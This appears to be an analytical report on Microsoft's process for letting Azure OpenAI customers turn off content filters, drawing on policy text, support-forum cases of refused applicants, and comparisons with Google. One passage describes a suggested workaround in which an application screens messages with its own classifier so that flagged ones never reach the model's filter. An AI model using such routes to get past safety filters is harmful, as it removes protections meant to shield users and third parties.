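| Which applications succeed | Customers who meet the requirements "can request approval" | Microsoft's eligibility page, June 2026 | None stated |
| Whether a refusal includes a reason | "Application Denial Reason (Optional)" | Refusal quoted by Bell, May 2026 | None stated |
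| How the criteria change | "as updated by Microsoft from time to time" | Microsoft's Product Terms, November 2026 | Usually 12 months' notice to customers who no longer qualify |
| Who loses access for breaking the rules | "at Microsoft's sole discretion" | Microsoft's Code of Conduct, April 2025 | The Product Terms require a "reasonable basis" for limiting access |

### From "sole discretion" to "criteria determined by Microsoft"

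In July 2024, Microsoft made access to Azure OpenAI "subject to Microsoft's sole discretion based on eligibility criteria and a vetting process". By June 2026 it had dropped that sentence, and it now refers to "eligibility criteria determined by Microsoft".

This changed little for customers who want to turn off the filters. The 2024 sentence was about access to the whole service, while the 2026 phrase is about particular restricted models. In both versions, Microsoft mentions additional criteria for the filters without listing them all. Customers who meet the 2026 requirements may ask for approval, but Microsoft doesn't promise it.

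In principle, criteria limit Microsoft more than sole discretion does, because an applicant who meets them can object to a refusal. But objecting is hard when Microsoft writes the criteria, keeps some unpublished and can change them.

The larger change is that the discretion affects fewer customers, because most no longer need approval to use the models.

### Changing the rules and withdrawing access

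Under the general Product Terms, the terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription stay fixed until the subscription ends. But Microsoft can update the Limited Access criteria separately during that time. It may also reassess a customer's eligibility "from time to time", even if the criteria haven't changed.

Microsoft also reserves the right to "revise and expand" the Code of Conduct's content requirements to address specific harms, and expects customers to follow the latest version. The Code gives no notice period, so a new ban on some kind of content could affect an approved customer sooner than a change in eligibility would. The customer might argue that the fixed terms protect it from the new ban, but the instruction to follow the latest version counts against that.

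The Code now uses the phrase "sole discretion" in its rule on violations, under which customers that Microsoft deems to have broken the Code or the Product Terms may lose access. The Product Terms are more restrained, saying that Microsoft may limit access to an AI service if it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that a customer has broken the Code. If Microsoft suspends a service under its general acceptable use policy, it must give reasonable notice unless it believes it has to act immediately.

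A customer that loses access could therefore argue that Microsoft needed a good reason. But Microsoft decides first, and the customer may have to make that argument after its software has stopped working.

Support staff can sometimes reverse a block. In September 2025 Nell (2025) asked on Microsoft's forum why Azure OpenAI had blocked the company's account and how to apply to unblock it. A Microsoft moderator later confirmed that the product team had restored access. The case was about ordinary access to the service, so it doesn't show how Microsoft would treat a customer who lost permission to turn off filters.

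### What applicants say about being refused

Several applicants have written on Microsoft's support forum about being refused. These accounts can't show how often Microsoft refuses, because people whose applications succeed have little reason to post.

Rahimi (2023), in *Data Science*, wrote that in July 2023 Microsoft turned down a financial technology company's request to change both the filters and abuse monitoring because it was an "UNMANAGED CUSTOMER". The company had made the request because of concerns about its customers' data. It opened a support ticket and talked to sales staff, but nobody could explain how to become a managed customer. A Microsoft employee replied that managed customers are on an internal "Managed Account List", and recommended a support ticket.

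Microsoft refused Hussein's startup as "Unmanaged" in March 2025. Hussein wanted the filter off to speed up the model, which was taking 50 seconds on average to start answering. Hussein contacted the startup's customer manager at Microsoft but got no response.

In May 2026 Microsoft gave the same reason for refusing Bell, whose startup handles sensitive data. The startup had already set the filters to block only high-severity content. When the filters blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, the startup removed everything that could be misread, but the filters blocked it again. After the refusal, Bell called the problem "a serious blocker" for the business.

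These companies had different reasons for applying, but all got the same answer. Microsoft may therefore check first whether an applicant has an account team, and never assess the use case of one that doesn't. The timing of Bell's refusal fits this explanation, since Bell first asked for help on 30 April and reported the refusal on 3 May, sooner than the 5 to 10 business days Microsoft gives for a review.

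Some applicants may get no reason, since the field for a reason is marked as optional. *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* (nonplasmic, 2025) reported a refusal in January 2025 without quoting a reason. A volunteer moderator suggested applying again with more detail about the use case and compliance measures. That would be sensible if the first form was too vague, but it wouldn't help if the problem was that the applicant had no account team.

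Applicants can also wait longer than expected. 坂井 applied to change abuse monitoring on 14 May 2025 and had heard nothing by 3 June, although Microsoft had estimated about 10 business days. An email to the review team also went unanswered. On the forum, a Microsoft moderator advised 坂井 to ask the sales team about becoming a managed customer, although Microsoft's FAQ rules out requests for that status. A sales team might still help a customer who plans to spend more, but Rahimi had already tried going through sales without success.

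Garcia Munoz, who was helping a non-profit build sexual-health chatbots, asked for advice in September 2024. The non-profit had not applied. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that it couldn't become a managed customer, and suggested adjusting the severity settings or adding a blocklist. Adjusting the settings might have helped, but a blocklist would not, because it blocks additional words and the filter was already blocking too much.

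### Can customers turn the filters off at all?

Answers on Microsoft's forum contradict each other on this. In October 2024, ManoharLakkoju, a Microsoft moderator, wrote that approved customers have "complete control over content filtering", but didn't mention that applicants need an account team. In April 2026, the moderator who answered Mujtaba wrote that modified guardrails "would disable content filtering".

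Three answers from November 2025 are more restrictive. Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service*, wanted a medical agent to recognise signs of self-harm and respond by calling other software. The accepted answer was that customers cannot fully disable Azure's filters because they are "mandatory for compliance". This may apply only to the agent service, where the rules could differ, but the wording is general. The answer also links to Microsoft's instructions for configuring filters, which explain how to apply to turn them off.

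The answer did include a workaround for Elhanafy that needs no approval. The application can run a separate classifier on each message before sending it to the model. If the classifier detects self-harm, the application calls the other software directly, so the message never reaches the model's filter.

Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI – Safety / Moderation Filter Blocks Clinical Psychology Transcriptions*, reported that the system blocked clinical notes even when they said the patient had no suicidal thoughts. Müller's company makes transcription software for psychologists and psychiatrists, whose notes have to record whether a patient has such thoughts. Müller had asked for an exception, and support staff said they had forwarded the request, but nothing had changed.

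A Microsoft moderator told Müller that "full removal" of self-harm protections was not supported on general-purpose endpoints (the connections through which software reaches the models). The moderator added that Microsoft does support "carefully scoped exceptions" for clinical settings that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Müller's deployment was in Switzerland, and the moderator didn't explain how the HIPAA requirement would apply there.

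The moderator also listed safeguards that Microsoft "generally" expects, including verified clinicians, audit logs and documented patient consent. The list is more specific than anything on Microsoft's eligibility page, but it comes from an informal reply, and Microsoft may not apply it to every application. One suggested workaround was for clinicians to approve each transcript before the model received it, but approval alone wouldn't change the words that triggered the block.

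Nine days later, the same moderator replied to van Halen (2025), whose service analyses crimes and cold cases. The thread, *Modified Content Filters / Managed Customer access*, is preserved on a mirror of Microsoft's forum. The moderator wrote that there was "no approval path" to fully remove the filters for sexual content involving minors, explicit violence or real-world exploitation, even for managed customers. The moderator then recommended applying for "Managed Customer Access" through the filter form, implying, apparently wrongly, that the form could grant managed status.

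Microsoft's documentation is a better guide than these replies because it is the official description of the settings, and Microsoft has consistently stated there that approved customers can turn the harm filters off. The moderator's answer on violence conflicts with the documentation. The answer on sexual content involving minors could still be right if Microsoft runs a separate check that customers can't adjust. Applicants who handle such material should ask Microsoft exactly what an approval would turn off.

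### Criticism from outside Microsoft's forum

Outsiders have said little about the filter application, and no researcher or civil society group appears to have published a detailed criticism of it. Lawyers and the legal press have criticised the managed-customer rule, but in connection with abuse monitoring. Their main concern was that Microsoft employees might read confidential prompts.

eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review Your Azure AI Prompts and Responses* (2024) summarised an article by Casey Flaherty, who had looked into how customers could opt out of human review and had run into the managed-customer rule. The blog's sarcastic paraphrase was "please submit a form that we cannot accept". Flaherty also pointed out that Microsoft had opted its own product, Microsoft Copilot, out of this review.

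Legal Dive, a publication for in-house lawyers, reported "mixed success" among law firms and technology companies seeking the same exemption. Relativity, NetDocuments, Clearbrief and Macro, which make software with legal uses, had received it. Legal Dive said managed status essentially meant being "a big enterprise client". One lawyer complained that the technology was supposed to help smaller firms compete with large ones.

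The criticism of the managed-customer rule also applies to the filter form, which has the same account-team condition, but the privacy complaint does not. The four exemptions show that Microsoft approves outside companies for modified abuse monitoring, but not how it treats requests to turn off filters.

### Is this much discretion justified?

One argument for discretion is that a filter can't account for context. A pathologist and someone planning to threaten a former partner could both ask for a description of the same wound. A reviewer can ask who will use the model, for what purpose and with which safeguards. A fixed list of approved professions would leave out some legitimate users and admit some careless ones. This argument supports reviewing each use case individually, but it doesn't justify refusing applicants because they have no account team, since their use case may then get no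 review.

Discretion can also help keep the option from abusers. Microsoft has reason to keep some checks private, because a dishonest applicant who knew every test could tailor its form to pass. But publishing the main criteria wouldn't help such applicants much, because some are hard to fake. For example, an applicant that claims to admit only licensed clinicians has to be able to prove it if Microsoft asks.

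Microsoft also needs to respond to new risks. If a new model gave unusually useful help with violence, Microsoft might want to tighten the criteria before customers' contracts came up for renewal. This would burden customers who have built a product around their permission. Twelve months' notice gives them time to adapt, and the exception for security lets Microsoft act sooner when the danger is serious. This seems a reasonable compromise, although a change to the Code could still surprise customers.

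The main objection is that Microsoft judges a customer's risk by its relationship with Microsoft's sales organisation. Even if account teams are good at spotting false applications, Microsoft could reduce the risk from smaller applicants in other ways, such as verifying their identity and limiting approval to one deployment with abuse monitoring left on. It could charge a fee to cover the cost.

Google, another large cloud provider, doesn't consider this kind of approval necessary. As of July 2026, Google's *Safety and content filters* lists the adjustable filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information stay on for everyone. Google does restrict BLOCK_NONE, a setting that reports scores without blocking anything. In *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, a thread on Google's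 forum, a developer quoted an error message saying that customers could get the setting through a Google account team or by switching to monthly invoiced billing. Google therefore also used account type as a condition, but gave customers without an account team another route. Google's current default doesn't prove that Microsoft could safely do the same, since the companies' models and monitoring may differ.

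Microsoft's eligibility page and FAQ don't mention any way to appeal. Refused applicants may apply again, but that is unlikely to help those refused as "Unmanaged". Microsoft describes the restriction as part of its commitment to responsible AI, but outsiders can't judge whether it serves that purpose if they can't see or challenge the decisions. This weakens the argument Microsoft could make that a private company doesn't owe anyone an appeal over an optional feature.

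Neither page gives figures for applications or approvals. Yearly totals with the main reasons for refusal would show how many applicants Microsoft turns away because of what they plan to do, and how many because they have no account team. Such totals would be of little use to an abuser. Microsoft might reply that companies don't usually publish these numbers, and that a low approval rate could put off legitimate applicants.
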